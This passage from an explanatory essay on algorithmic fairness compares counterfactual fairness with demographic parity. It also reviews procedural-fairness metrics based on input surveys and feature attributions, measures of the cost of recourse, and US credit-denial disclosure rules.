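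Silva objects that a counterfactually fair predictor does recognise a candidate who earned a score despite a disability. If two people have the same actual score and only one has the disability, that person would have scored higher without it, and the other would have scored lower with it. A predictor that rises with both potential scores, with and without the disability, must therefore rank the disabled candidate at least as high. This is correct, and the university's fitted model does give disabled candidates some credit. However, it gives 4 points where 8 are due, so Silva's argument supports the criterion but not the models people use to apply it. Silva agrees that selection is an extremely important problem.

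It is sometimes possible to prove that a dataset has this problem. Write S = 1 for people who are in the data. If ignorability holds there, as well as in the population at large, then for every file x that occurs in group a:

P(S = 1 | X = x, A = a) ≤ P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

At the university, the right side is 2/3 for the second group, but the left side reaches 1 because everyone in that group who would score 57 or more applies. The Adult census records fail the test in the same way. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to enter that dataset, but it includes everyone in the census who met certain conditions, such as having worked some hours and earned more than $100 in the year. No model with independent background factors can give the right counterfactuals for those records, which undermines the experiments that Nabi and Shpitser ran on them, as well as those in a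 2019 paper by Silvia Chiappa. A dataset that passes the test may still have the problem.

Fawkes and colleagues apply this analysis to sex, which is close to random at birth. They leave out race because ignorability is implausible for race even at birth. A child's race is correlated with the parents' education, wealth and neighbourhood. Treating the parents' race as protected too only moves the problem back a generation.

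### Is it just demographic parity?

If counterfactuals are hard to establish, a simpler criterion that gives the same results would be useful. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim that demographic parity is such a criterion, and they support the claim with two theorems.

One of their theorems is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. They prove this by averaging the fairness condition over all members of one group, which shows that the group's predictions have the same distribution as they would if all its members belonged to the other group. If background factors have the same distribution in both groups, this is also the distribution of predictions for the other group's actual members, so demographic parity holds.

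The other theorem goes in the opposite direction, showing that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. The proof defines the background factor as the prediction itself. Parity guarantees that this factor is independent of the protected attribute. A predictor that repeats it therefore gives the same answer whatever group the person belongs to, which meets the definition.

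Rosenblatt and Witter then compared the causal methods of Kusner and colleagues with two simple rules on the law-school data. Both rules start from an ordinary regression that uses everything, including race and sex. One rescales each group's predictions to have the average and spread of the whole population. The other gives a person at, say, the 70th percentile of their group the prediction at the 70th percentile of the whole population. The last column of the table shows the result of a test for differences between the four combinations of race and sex, where a value near 0 is strong evidence that parity fails:

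| Method | Prediction error | Parity test (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 (estimated knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 (remainders of scores) | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaling by average and spread | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rescaling by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the simple rules are fairer, more accurate and more efficient than the existing methods. The table supports this in the comparison with Level 2, which meets parity but has a larger error than the simple rules. Level 3 is more accurate than either simple rule, but it fails the parity test.

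Rosenblatt and Witter also compared how the methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The two simple rules kept the order given by the full regression, while the causal methods changed it drastically and produced different orders from one another. Rosenblatt and Witter think a method can be trusted only if it preserves the order within each group, because an applicant who did better than another in the same group under unfair conditions should also do better once the unfairness is gone.

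### Silva's rebuttal

Silva argues that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other. Counterfactual fairness implies parity only in special causal graphs, where the predictor's inputs are independent of the protected attribute. In other graphs, a counterfactually fair predictor may use variables that are correlated with the attribute but not caused by it. For example, a lender that protects the applicant's race but uses the mother's race is counterfactually fair and will usually violate parity. Fawkes and colleagues require the list of protected attributes to include causes of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race. Silva replies that the definition never required this and that the choice of list is a value judgement. Path-specific versions of the criterion also have no simple connection with parity.

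The special graph is reasonable in some cases. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity in Berkeley admissions if no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables, or both department choice and admission. Any valid test for parity is then also a test for counterfactual fairness, and the university's overall gap in admission rates between men and women is evidence against counterfactual fairness.

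Silva disputes the other theorem, arguing that calling a prediction a background factor does not make it one. The prejudiced committee that admits male engineers and female nurses satisfies parity because it admits half of each sex. Following the proof, someone could define the background factor as "admitted" or "refused", assert that sex does not affect it, and declare the committee counterfactually fair, even though every decision depends on the applicant's sex.

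Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already specified. Their theorem concerns a modeller who is free to invent one. Read that way, the proof works, but it shows only that the predictor is counterfactually fair under some causal model. It does not show that the predictor is fair to an applicant whose actual circumstances follow a different model. Zhang and colleagues give another example of how parity can fall short of counterfactual fairness: a university could satisfy parity even if the only women it admitted were those who had faced few barriers.

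Silva also does not count the changed rankings against the causal methods. These methods discard different information, so Silva expects them to rank people differently, especially when test scores predict grades as poorly as they do here. When Silva applied the rank rule separately to the students' real first-year grades and to the regression's predictions, the two resulting orders agreed only weakly. Preserving the regression's order therefore does not preserve the order of merit, and it is hard to see why an applicant should care about that order.

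A narrower version of the claim holds if one background factor determines each score, always in the same direction, and is independent of the group. Ranking people within their own group then recovers that factor. The university could admit the top half of each group and get pass marks of 69 and 61, the same ones it derived from its causal model. Under these assumptions, the causal model adds little. But under the altered model, the same pass marks would reverse everybody's decision, so the simple rule depends on the assumptions as much as the causal one does.

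Checking for parity can also reveal a bad causal model. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is fair under the standard kind of model must satisfy parity on the data the model fits. Level 3 assumed that its error terms were independent of race and sex, so its failure to satisfy parity is evidence against that assumption. Passing the check proves much less, because a truly fair rule can fail it. In the variation where weaker members of the second group do not apply, the truly fair rule of admitting everyone with a U of at least 9 accepts 50% of the first group's applicants and 75% of the second's.

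*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still makes the stronger claim that the criteria are equivalent. It cites the two theorems as proof and gives the equivalence as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness.

### When a group metric does coincide

Anthis and Veitch ask which group metric, if any, matches counterfactual fairness, and find that the answer depends on how the data came to be biased. They assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious". This means that once the attribute is known, only the inputs it does not affect carry information about the outcome. Three kinds of bias then correspond to three metrics. One is what they call calibration, which applies predictive parity to unfavourable predictions as well as favourable ones:

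| Source of bias | Example | Matching metric | Gap in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome | Police bias affects which crimes enter the records | Demographic parity | −0.0005 |
| Entry into the data depends on group and outcome | Sick people and richer people are likelier to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds | −0.0021 |
| Entry depends on group and inputs | A bank's records cover only people who chose that bank | Calibration | 0.0040 |

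The last column comes from a test in which Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute and each bias in turn to the Adult records. The counterfactually fair predictor came close to satisfying the matching metric each time. Its gaps on the other metrics ranged from 0.08 to 0.82 in size.

The results are useful to an auditor who knows where the bias comes from, because a large gap on the matching metric is then evidence against counterfactual fairness. Inferring counterfactual fairness from parity needs more care, because Anthis and Veitch also assume **faithfulness**, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. Silva's standardised score and the two rescaling rules satisfy parity by cancelling the effect of the group, so an auditor cannot infer from parity that such predictors are counterfactually fair.

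Generali Lince and colleagues, whose 2026 method corrects finished models, propose a compromise that requires parity among people of the same ability. This condition is stronger than overall parity, and they present it as compatible with Silva's rebuttal. Because they redraw the noise, it also does not depend on the correlation between two potential scores, which cannot be observed. Anyone who knows people's ability can check the condition by comparing groups of real people, but ability has to be estimated, and nobody can verify the estimate.

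In their simulated data, where ability raised scores in one group and lowered them in the other, enforcing only overall parity left 25% of the original counterfactual unfairness. Their own method removed all of it, but its error was about 18% higher. On the law-school data, with ability estimated by the Level 2 method, enforcing overall parity removed 91% of the unfairness and reduced accuracy by almost the same amount as their method, so the two criteria nearly agreed. When a neural network estimated ability instead, enforcing overall parity increased the measured unfairness to 16.6 times its original level.

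## Measuring procedural fairness by the inputs used and the consistency of reasons

The causal criteria evaluate a procedure by the decisions it produces, or would produce in other circumstances. Some researchers have tried to measure the fairness of the procedure itself, starting from psychologists' findings about which procedures people accept as fair.

In a 1975 book, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported experiments, such as mock trials, on ways of settling disputes. Participants tended to consider a procedure fairer when it let them present their side of the case, even if they lost. Later researchers called this opportunity **voice**. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge procedures. A fair procedure applies the same standards to everyone at all times (consistency), relies on correct information (accuracy),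 and keeps out the decision-maker's self-interest and prejudices (freedom from bias). It also allows mistakes to be corrected, takes account of everyone it affects, and respects ethical standards.

Voice is hard to define as a property of a classifier because applicants have no chance to argue their case to a formula. Researchers have therefore concentrated on which inputs a classifier uses and whether it weighs them the same way for similar people from different groups, both of which they can observe.

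### Asking people which inputs are fair

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define the **process fairness** of a classifier as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair to use. If R is the set of respondents, F the set of inputs, and R_f the respondents who consider input f fair, then:

Process fairness of F = |⋂ R_f| / |R|

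The symbol ⋂ picks out the people who belong to R_f for every input f in F, and the bars count them.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ask people which inputs are fair because a dataset leaves out much of what makes an input fair or unfair. It does not record whether people chose the characteristic, how reliably anyone can measure it, whether using it invades their privacy, or whether it has any causal bearing on the outcome. Ordinary people know a good deal about these things but are much worse at guessing how an input will change the decisions, so the researchers calculate those effects from the data and add two variants of the score. For inputs that make predictions more accurate, one variant counts the people who would accept the input if it had that effect. For inputs that increase the disparity between groups, the other counts the people who would accept the input even if it did so.

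Suppose ten people, numbered 1 to 10, judge three inputs to a tool that predicts reoffending:

| Input | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair even if it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 1–9 | 1–10 | 1–8 |
| Age | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–3 |
| Race | 4 and 5 | 3–6 | 5 |

A tool that uses only prior offences has a process fairness of 0.9. Adding age reduces this to 0.4, and adding race as well reduces it to 0.1, because only person 4 accepts all three. If prior offences and age raise accuracy but race does not, the accuracy variant is 0.2 (persons 4 and 5). If only race raises disparity, the disparity variant is 0, because the one person who would still accept race does not accept age.

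Adding an input can never raise the score, and a tool with no inputs has a perfect score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also prove that an added input lowers the score less when people already object to other inputs. In the example, adding race lowers the score by 0.7 if the tool otherwise uses only prior offences, and by 0.3 if it already uses age. This property lets a computer search quickly for good sets of inputs. It also means that once a developer has accepted one unpopular input, accepting another lowers the score less.

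### What the surveys found

In a pilot study, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016), 100 American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged nine inputs from the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. The shares who considered six of them fair were:

| Input | With no further information | If it raises accuracy | If it raises racial disparity |
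|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

In the 2018 study, 200 American workers judged each input, and the order was the same. People were most willing to accept facts about the current charge and the adult record, then juvenile offences, and were least willing to accept age, sex and race. The researchers noticed that the more acceptable inputs mostly describe things a defendant chose to do. A second survey covered 30 inputs for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police is carrying an illegal weapon, and the pattern was similar. Suspicion of a violent crime scored higher than "acting furtively", which scored higher than sex or race. Matching a suspect's description was an exception, since people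 accepted it even though it concerns a person's body, presumably because it is obviously relevant to the case.

Respondents' answers differed by politics but barely by sex or race. Very conservative workers considered the inputs fairer than very liberal workers did. When told that an input would increase disparity, very liberal workers lowered their ratings much more than very conservative workers did.

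To measure the effect on accuracy, the pilot compared classifiers trained on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine inputs. With no inputs, a classifier is right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate combination reached 68.1%, but only 12% of respondents accepted all of its inputs. A classifier using only prior offences, which 95% accepted, reached 63.0%, or about 60% of the possible improvement over using no inputs. Most of the remaining gain comes from age, which predicts reoffending well but is rejected by most people.

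The results for outcomes were more encouraging. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues added the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people to the gap in false negative rates. In both datasets, every classifier with high process fairness had a small total gap, apparently because the inputs people accepted carried little information about race. The researchers warn that this need not hold elsewhere. It could fail in a segregated city, where respondents might see nothing wrong with using postcodes even though they correlate with race.

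### Popular opinion as a standard

A survey can record people's prejudices. In the pilot, most respondents would accept the use of gender if it made predictions more accurate, and two in five would accept race. A majority can also outvote the people an input hurts. If a group makes up 10% of the population and all its members object to an input that everyone else accepts, the classifier still scores 0.9. Reporting the score separately for each group would reveal the problem, but the formula does not require it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask, and say that experts could replace them. The choice of whom to ask may matter more than anything in the formula. I think the score is a reasonable measure of whether the public would tolerate a procedure, which is useful to know, but it poorly measures whether the public is right.

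The disparity variant offers some protection against proxies, because people must approve an input again if they learn that it widens the gap between groups. But the test trains a classifier on each input alone, so it can miss inputs that reveal race only in combination. Removing an unpopular input also leaves its proxies in place. And the score depends on which inputs the classifier has, not on how it uses them, so an input that barely affects any decision counts as much as one that determines most of them.

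### Comparing the reasons for similar people

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, make that last point their main objection and propose measuring how a model uses its inputs. They argue that similar people from different groups should get their decisions for similar reasons. This applies individual fairness to reasons instead of decisions, so it can distinguish a lender that uses income from one that reaches the same decisions using postcodes.

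They represent a model's reasons with **feature attribution**, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Their main method is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of repaying. For one applicant, the estimate is 70% from income alone, 60% from time in the job alone, and 90% from both. Income adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered second, so its attribution is the average, 25. Time in the job adds 10 or 20, so its attribution is 15. The two attributions add up to the 40-point difference between this applicant and the average. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order.

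The metric then works as follows:

1. **Match.** Pick 50 people at random from one group, and for each find the person in the other group with the most similar file. Do the same starting from the other group, which makes 100 pairs.
2. **Explain.** Calculate the attributions for both people in every pair. This gives one set of 100 explanations for each group.
3. **Compare.** Measure the distance between the two sets by their maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.
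4. **Shuffle.** Pool the explanations, divide them at random into two new sets, and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times. The score is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
5. **Decide.** Call the model procedurally unfair if the score is 0.05 or less.

The score is a p-value, so a score of 0.6 means only that the test found no clear difference, not that the model is 60% fair. Wang and colleagues varied the number of pairs and found that the test misses more unfairness when there are fewer. The test also compares the two sets as wholes, not the two people in each pair. If a model gave extra weight to income for half of the women and for the male counterparts of the other half, the differences could balance out and the model could pass.

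Wang and colleagues tested the metric on one synthetic dataset and eight real ones, covering income, credit, banking, law school and reoffending. For each dataset they built one model that should pass and one that should fail. The first used only inputs that had little correlation with the protected attribute. In the second, the attribute pushed the two groups' decisions in opposite directions. The models designed to fail all scored 0.012 or less. The models designed to pass scored at least 0.94, except on the German credit data, where the score was 0.525. That dataset has only 1,000 people, and the test portion only 200, so many of the "similar" pairs were not very similar. Drawing pairs from all 1,000 raised the score to 0.708. Wang and colleagues recommend drawing pairs from at least 1,000 people.

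This test is weaker than it looks, because they identified the failing models by inspecting attributions, the same evidence the metric uses. In a more convincing second experiment, they took simple logistic models and gradually increased the weight on the protected attribute by hand, and the score fell on every dataset.

### When process and outcome part

Process and outcome often agreed in these experiments, but not always. The table gives some of the exceptions. Wang and colleagues treat a gap above 0.10 as unfair:

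| Model | Process score | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data, ordinary training | 0.619 | 0.239 | 0.214 |
| COMPAS data, three selected inputs | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.162 |
| Dutch census, nine selected inputs | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| Adult census records, ordinary training | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.099 |
| German credit, resampled to be less equal | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.063 |

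The ordinary model for the COMPAS data had race among its inputs, yet it passed the process test. Wang and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the input-based definition, which would have given the model a low score. Its outcomes were still very unequal. This is possible because the metric matches Black defendants with other defendants who have similar records, so it doesn't measure why the records differ on average or whether police bias contributed. The last two rows show the reverse, where a model with clearly different reasons for the two groups stays within the limit for equal opportunity.

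Matching causes a further problem in the car insurance example. Lee and Max have equally red cars, so the metric could pair them, although Max is far more aggressive. Under the formula based on colour alone, colour adds $50 to both premiums. The reasons match, but Lee pays $50 too much. Under the formula that uses colour and group, colour adds $100 for each driver, while group adds $100 for Max and subtracts $100 for Lee. This formula charges both drivers correctly, even though its reasons differ. A comparison of reasons can therefore go wrong in the same way as a swap test, because it takes the recorded data as given.

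Strong proxies are easier to catch. The nearest match for someone whose file contains "husband" may well be someone whose file contains "wife", and the difference will appear in the attributions. Wang and colleagues use such differences to trace unfairness to particular inputs, repeating the test for one input at a time. In the synthetic data, the procedure found the protected attribute and its proxy in every run. In the Adult records, it always found sex and family relationship, and sometimes hours worked or race. Removing these inputs and retraining sharply raised most of the process scores and narrowed the outcome gaps, while accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on average.

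### Can anyone trust an attribution?

These measures depend on attributions that accurately describe the model, and a developer can tamper with them. Wang and colleagues describe work by Botty Dimanov and others, who adjusted trained models until the protected attribute had almost no attribution. The models performed about as well as before, and their outcomes were still unfair. Wang and colleagues adapt this technique as a second way to repair a model, by reducing the attributions of every input their test has identified, including proxies. This also narrowed the outcome gaps somewhat, which suggests that the repair changed more than the attributions. But a regulator who saw only the improved attributions could not tell whether the developer had repaired the model or hidden its unfairness.

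Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, argue that methods that explain a finished model from the outside are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair process. This is partly because researchers have repeatedly fooled such methods, and partly because a claim about how group membership affects a model's reasoning is causal, so observational data cannot establish it without causal assumptions. Their argument seems right for an auditor who can only query a lender's model, but an auditor who can inspect the model and its training has more evidence.

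Even when no one is trying to mislead, attributions can differ because methods divide credit among the inputs differently. Wang and colleagues compared SHAP with two faster methods and found that the resulting scores were almost perfectly correlated. But they made this comparison on logistic models, which give each input one fixed weight and so leave little room for the methods to differ. The result is only weak evidence that the methods would give similar scores on neural networks, which Wang and colleagues used in most of their other experiments.

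### Training for a fair process or for equal outcomes

A developer can also build the comparison of reasons into training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, did this by adding a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error. For each person in the training data, the penalty is the total difference between their attributions and those of the most similar person in the other group. This compares people pair by pair, so differences in opposite directions cannot cancel. The results on seven datasets, some of them resampled to be less equal, were:

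| | Accuracy | Process score | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary training | 84.4% | 0.158 | 0.191 |
| Average, with the penalty | 83.5% | 0.917 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS data, ordinary training | 68.1% | 0.619 | 0.239 |
| COMPAS data, with the penalty | 68.3% | 0.982 | 0.261 |

On average, a more consistent process also made outcomes more equal, with little loss of accuracy. On the COMPAS data, however, it made them slightly less equal.

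Wang and colleagues found a different effect when they trained for equal outcomes, using three standard methods for achieving demographic parity. All three narrowed the parity gap, but the process scores stayed close to zero. On the COMPAS and law-school data, where ordinary training had produced a fairly consistent process, these methods made it inconsistent. According to the attributions, this happened because the protected attribute began to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the inequality in the data. After ordinary training, it had either made no clear difference or favoured the advantaged group. Hardt and colleagues had described the same effect in theory, using the example of a lender that must start considering group membership to meet equalized odds.

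Wang and colleagues confirmed the offsetting with logistic models in which they set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. With a weight of zero, the parity gap reflected the data alone. A weight in favour of the advantaged group widened the gap, while increasing the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group narrowed it and eventually reversed it.

They conclude that unequal outcomes come from biased data and an unfair process, and that the process has the stronger influence. Their results fit the claim that both contribute. When they removed group information from the data and also trained for consistency, the parity gaps were 0.053 or less. The ranking is much less certain, because they chose how unfair to make the process. They also count a dataset as biased when its favourable outcomes are more common in one group. If two groups really do repay loans at different rates, a lender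 may have to take that difference into account, and calling it bias assumes that parity is the right goal.

Whether the offsetting is itself unfair depends on a similar judgement. Someone who cares about consistency will object that a parity-trained model treats two people with the same file differently, while someone who thinks the files already reflect unequal treatment will see the difference as a correction.

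### Do models with equal outcomes reason alike?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, study this question in models for credit and income. They match each person with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances, then check whether the model gives both the same prediction and whether it does so for the same reasons. They focus mainly on cases where the predictions agree but the reasons differ, which they call hidden bias. For example, a lender might approve a man for his credit score and a financially similar woman for her employment history.

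Popoola and Sheppard use integrated gradients, which measures each input's contribution relative to a reference person, and the choice of reference can create false differences. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 and a counterpart in the other group earns $62,000, while their groups' average incomes are $50,000 and $55,000. If each person is compared with their own group's average, income's contributions are proportional to $10,000 for the applicant and $7,000 for the counterpart, even if the model weighs income identically for everyone. Popoola and Sheppard therefore use the same reference for both. With a reference income of $50,000, the contributions are proportional to $10,000 and $12,000.

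They then scale each list of attributions to length 1, so that only the balance between inputs matters, and take half the distance between the two lists:

Δ = ½‖g − g̃‖

Here g and g̃ are the scaled lists. Δ is 0 for identical reasoning and 1 for exactly opposite reasoning. If a decision rests entirely on income for one person and entirely on employment for the other, Δ is about 0.71.

The clearest result comes from the Adult records, with sex as the protected attribute. An established method for enforcing equalized odds reduced the largest gap in error rates from 0.124 to 0.048, but the average Δ rose from 0.48 to 0.60 and the share of people with hidden bias rose from 68% to 93%. In American mortgage data from 2024, with race as the protected attribute, a model with no fairness constraint had an odds gap of only 0.006, yet 51% of people fell into the hidden-bias category. Popoola and Sheppard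 also trained models with a penalty on Δ, which reduced hidden bias to 1% in both datasets. On the Adult records, the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds, fell only from 0.678 to 0.656.

These results support the claim that equal error rates do not guarantee consistent reasons. The percentages are harder to trust, because the paper gives no cut-off for how different two explanations must be before they count as different reasoning. A single formula that treats everyone alike will also produce different attributions for two people whose files are imperfectly matched. If one applicant is above the reference in income and the counterpart is above it in savings, Δ can reach 0.71 without any discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that poor matches leave some residual difference, but that difference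 may be large. In their synthetic data, the correct answer depended only on financial inputs that had no connection with the group. The unconstrained model predicted it almost perfectly, yet the metric still classified 39% of people as cases of hidden bias.

Several of the comparisons are also weaker than they appear. On the German credit data, three fairness methods left about 90% of people subject to hidden bias, but their odds gaps ranged from 0.18 to 0.34, so they are poor examples of models with fair outcomes. On the Adult records, four of the five fairness methods widened the odds gap.

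When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model for consistent reasons alone, its odds gap on the German data fell to exactly zero, probably because the model had stopped distinguishing between applicants. Its F1 score was 0.8235. In this dataset 70% of applicants are good risks, so a lender that approved everybody would have the same F1 score (2 × 0.7 / 1.7) and an odds gap of zero. They also report that strong penalties pushed models towards giving everyone nearly the same prediction. This is a simpler explanation of the zero gap than theirs, which is that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal.

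### Consistently bad reasons

A model is perfectly consistent if it approves everybody, or if it refuses everybody with an odd house number. Comparing reasons across groups cannot reveal that the reasons are unsound, or that they penalise all applicants alike for living in a neighbourhood that banks once refused to serve. Leventhal's list rightly separates consistency from accuracy, since a procedure can have either one without the other.

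Asking people which inputs are fair to use helps with some of these cases. Hardly anyone would accept house numbers as a basis for lending, so survey respondents would reject the rule that the comparison of reasons fails to detect. Comparing reasons can also reveal when a lender uses only inputs that people consider fair but weighs them differently for men and women. Using both measures is better than using either alone, although a neighbourhood variable that most respondents consider harmless could still pass both.

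Neither measure captures voice, or the chance to correct a mistake. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that equal attributions are necessary but not sufficient for what they call epistemic fairness, the equal ability of all groups to understand an explanation and act on it. For example, two refused applicants may both be told that their savings are too low, when only one of them is able to save more.

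## What a refused person can learn, contest and change

Xiang and Raji object that computer scientists have taken the term "procedural fairness" from law and narrowed it to a question about a model's inputs. Lawyers use it for how an institution treats the person it is deciding about: whether it gives notice and reasons, hears the person's side and allows a review. Xiang and Raji therefore want researchers to examine the organisation around the model, including whether people can contest its decisions and whether anyone does due diligence on the model.

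Suppose two lenders use the same model, and an applicant's file wrongly includes a default by someone with a similar name. One lender's refusal letter mentions the default, and an employee corrects the file when the applicant complains. The other lender sends a form letter and ignores the applicant's reply. Both lenders get the same results on every criterion described so far, because they use the same model and data, but only the first lender's applicant gets the loan.

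Xiang and Raji don't propose a way to measure this. The number of successful appeals would be an ambiguous measure, because a low number might mean that the model is rarely wrong, that reviewers approve whatever it recommends, or that people with good cases don't appeal. A hearing also does little to correct a bad rule if the reviewer only checks that the lender applied it correctly.

### The cost of reversing a refusal

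What a refused person would have to change is easier to measure. **Recourse** is a person's ability to reverse a model's decision by changing inputs they can act on, and its cost is that of the cheapest change that works:

minimise c(δ; x) over the changes δ in F(x), subject to f(x + δ) = approve

Here x is the person's file, f is the decision rule and F(x) is the set of changes open to that person, which usually excludes changing things like age. The cost c can also differ from person to person.

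Suppose a lender gives applicants 1 point for each $100 of monthly income and 2 points for each $1,000 of savings, and approves everyone with at least 60 points. Dan earns $3,000 a month and has $10,000 in savings. Ella earns $4,000 and has $5,000. Both score 50, which is 10 points short. For either of them, saving another $1,000 takes 4 units of effort. Dan can also raise his monthly income by $100 with 1 unit of effort, but Ella looks after a parent and can't take on more paid work. Dan's easiest way to reach 60 points is to earn $1,000 more a month, which takes 10 units of effort. Ella has to save another $5,000, which takes 20.

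Differences like this can persist when approval rates are equal. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two groups have the same average income, but incomes are more spread out in the second. A card company approves everyone above the average, and these are exactly the people it should approve. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold. But if the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000, refused applicants fall short of the cutoff by an average of about $8,000 in the first group and $16,000 in the second.

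The company's rule can even be counterfactually fair. If belonging to the other group would double or halve each person's distance from the average, nobody would cross the average, so no decision would change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore propose a separate criterion, under which each person's cost of recourse must be the same as it would have been in another group. They prove that a classifier meets this criterion if the protected attribute does not affect the inputs, the actions open to people or the costs of those actions. Ella's recourse is unfair if, as a man, she would not have had to look after her parent, even if the score uses only inputs that sex does not affect.

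### Actions have side effects

A **counterfactual explanation** describes the most similar file that the model would have approved. If we measure distance in the units of the score, the nearest approved file for both Dan and Ella has $200 more in monthly income and $4,000 more in savings. Ella can't follow this advice, and following it would take Dan 18 units of effort instead of 10.

The search for the nearest approved file also treats income and savings as unrelated. Suppose Dan saves part of any extra pay, and by the time he reapplies, each additional $100 a month has added $500 to his savings. Each $100 then raises his score by 2 points, and he needs only $500 more a month. **Causal recourse** accounts for such effects by applying the three-step counterfactual procedure to the inputs the person acts on.

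| | Dan | Ella |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest approved file | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cheapest change, with inputs treated as independent | 10 | 20 |
| Cheapest change, with effects on savings included | 5 | 20 |

Side effects can also work against the applicant. Someone who moves to a better-paid job may lose points for time with the same employer and be refused again. The drawback of causal recourse is that it requires a causal model, which is itself uncertain.

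Von Kügelgen and colleagues measured the cost of causal recourse on the Adult census records, using a classifier that did not take sex, age or nationality as inputs. They sampled ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of the eight groups defined by these attributes, then calculated the cost for each person and for that person's counterfactual versions in the other seven groups. People could change their education, type of employment, occupation and working hours. The average cost differed by up to 33.3 between groups, and a person's cost differed from that of their counterfactual versions by 24.3 on average.

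The largest difference, 61.5, was for a married woman of 38 or over who was not from the United States and worked 25 hours a week without pay. The smallest change that would have given her a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, a change measured at 67. If she had been an American man in the same age group, she would have needed a professional degree and a private-sector job, a change measured at 5.5.

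These costs are not believable measures of effort. The 67 is 92 minus 25, while a degree counts as a few steps on a numbered schooling scale, so one more hour of work a week counts about as much as a whole level of education. A realistic estimate of the effort a professional degree takes could shrink the gap or reverse it. The causal model is also doubtful, since the Adult records failed the selection test of Fawkes and colleagues. The experiment does show that a classifier can ignore group membership and still offer very different routes to people from different groups.

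### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. The statement must be "specific" and give the principal reasons, according to a Federal Register notice published by Justia (2024). The lender can include it in the refusal notice or tell applicants that they have 60 days to request it, and must then respond within 30 days of a request, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. Under guidance reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a lender that considered only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An informal refusal can also count. If a lender tells a customer that a past bankruptcy rules out a mortgage, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, treats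 the lender as having refused an application.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps people correct errors. If a refusal relied on a credit bureau's report, the lender must tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute its contents, and must disclose any credit score it used, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* explains. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that someone refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history.

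The duty to give reasons has so far remained in place despite the federal retreat from disparate impact. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Appendix C to Part 1002*, still contained the sample refusal notices when checked on 24 August 2026, a month after the "effects test" for credit ended. But neither law entitles an applicant to a hearing with the lender, or to know how large a change would reverse the decision. Dan's lender could comply by telling him that his income is too low.

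From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has also adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, as reported in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

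### European rights to an explanation

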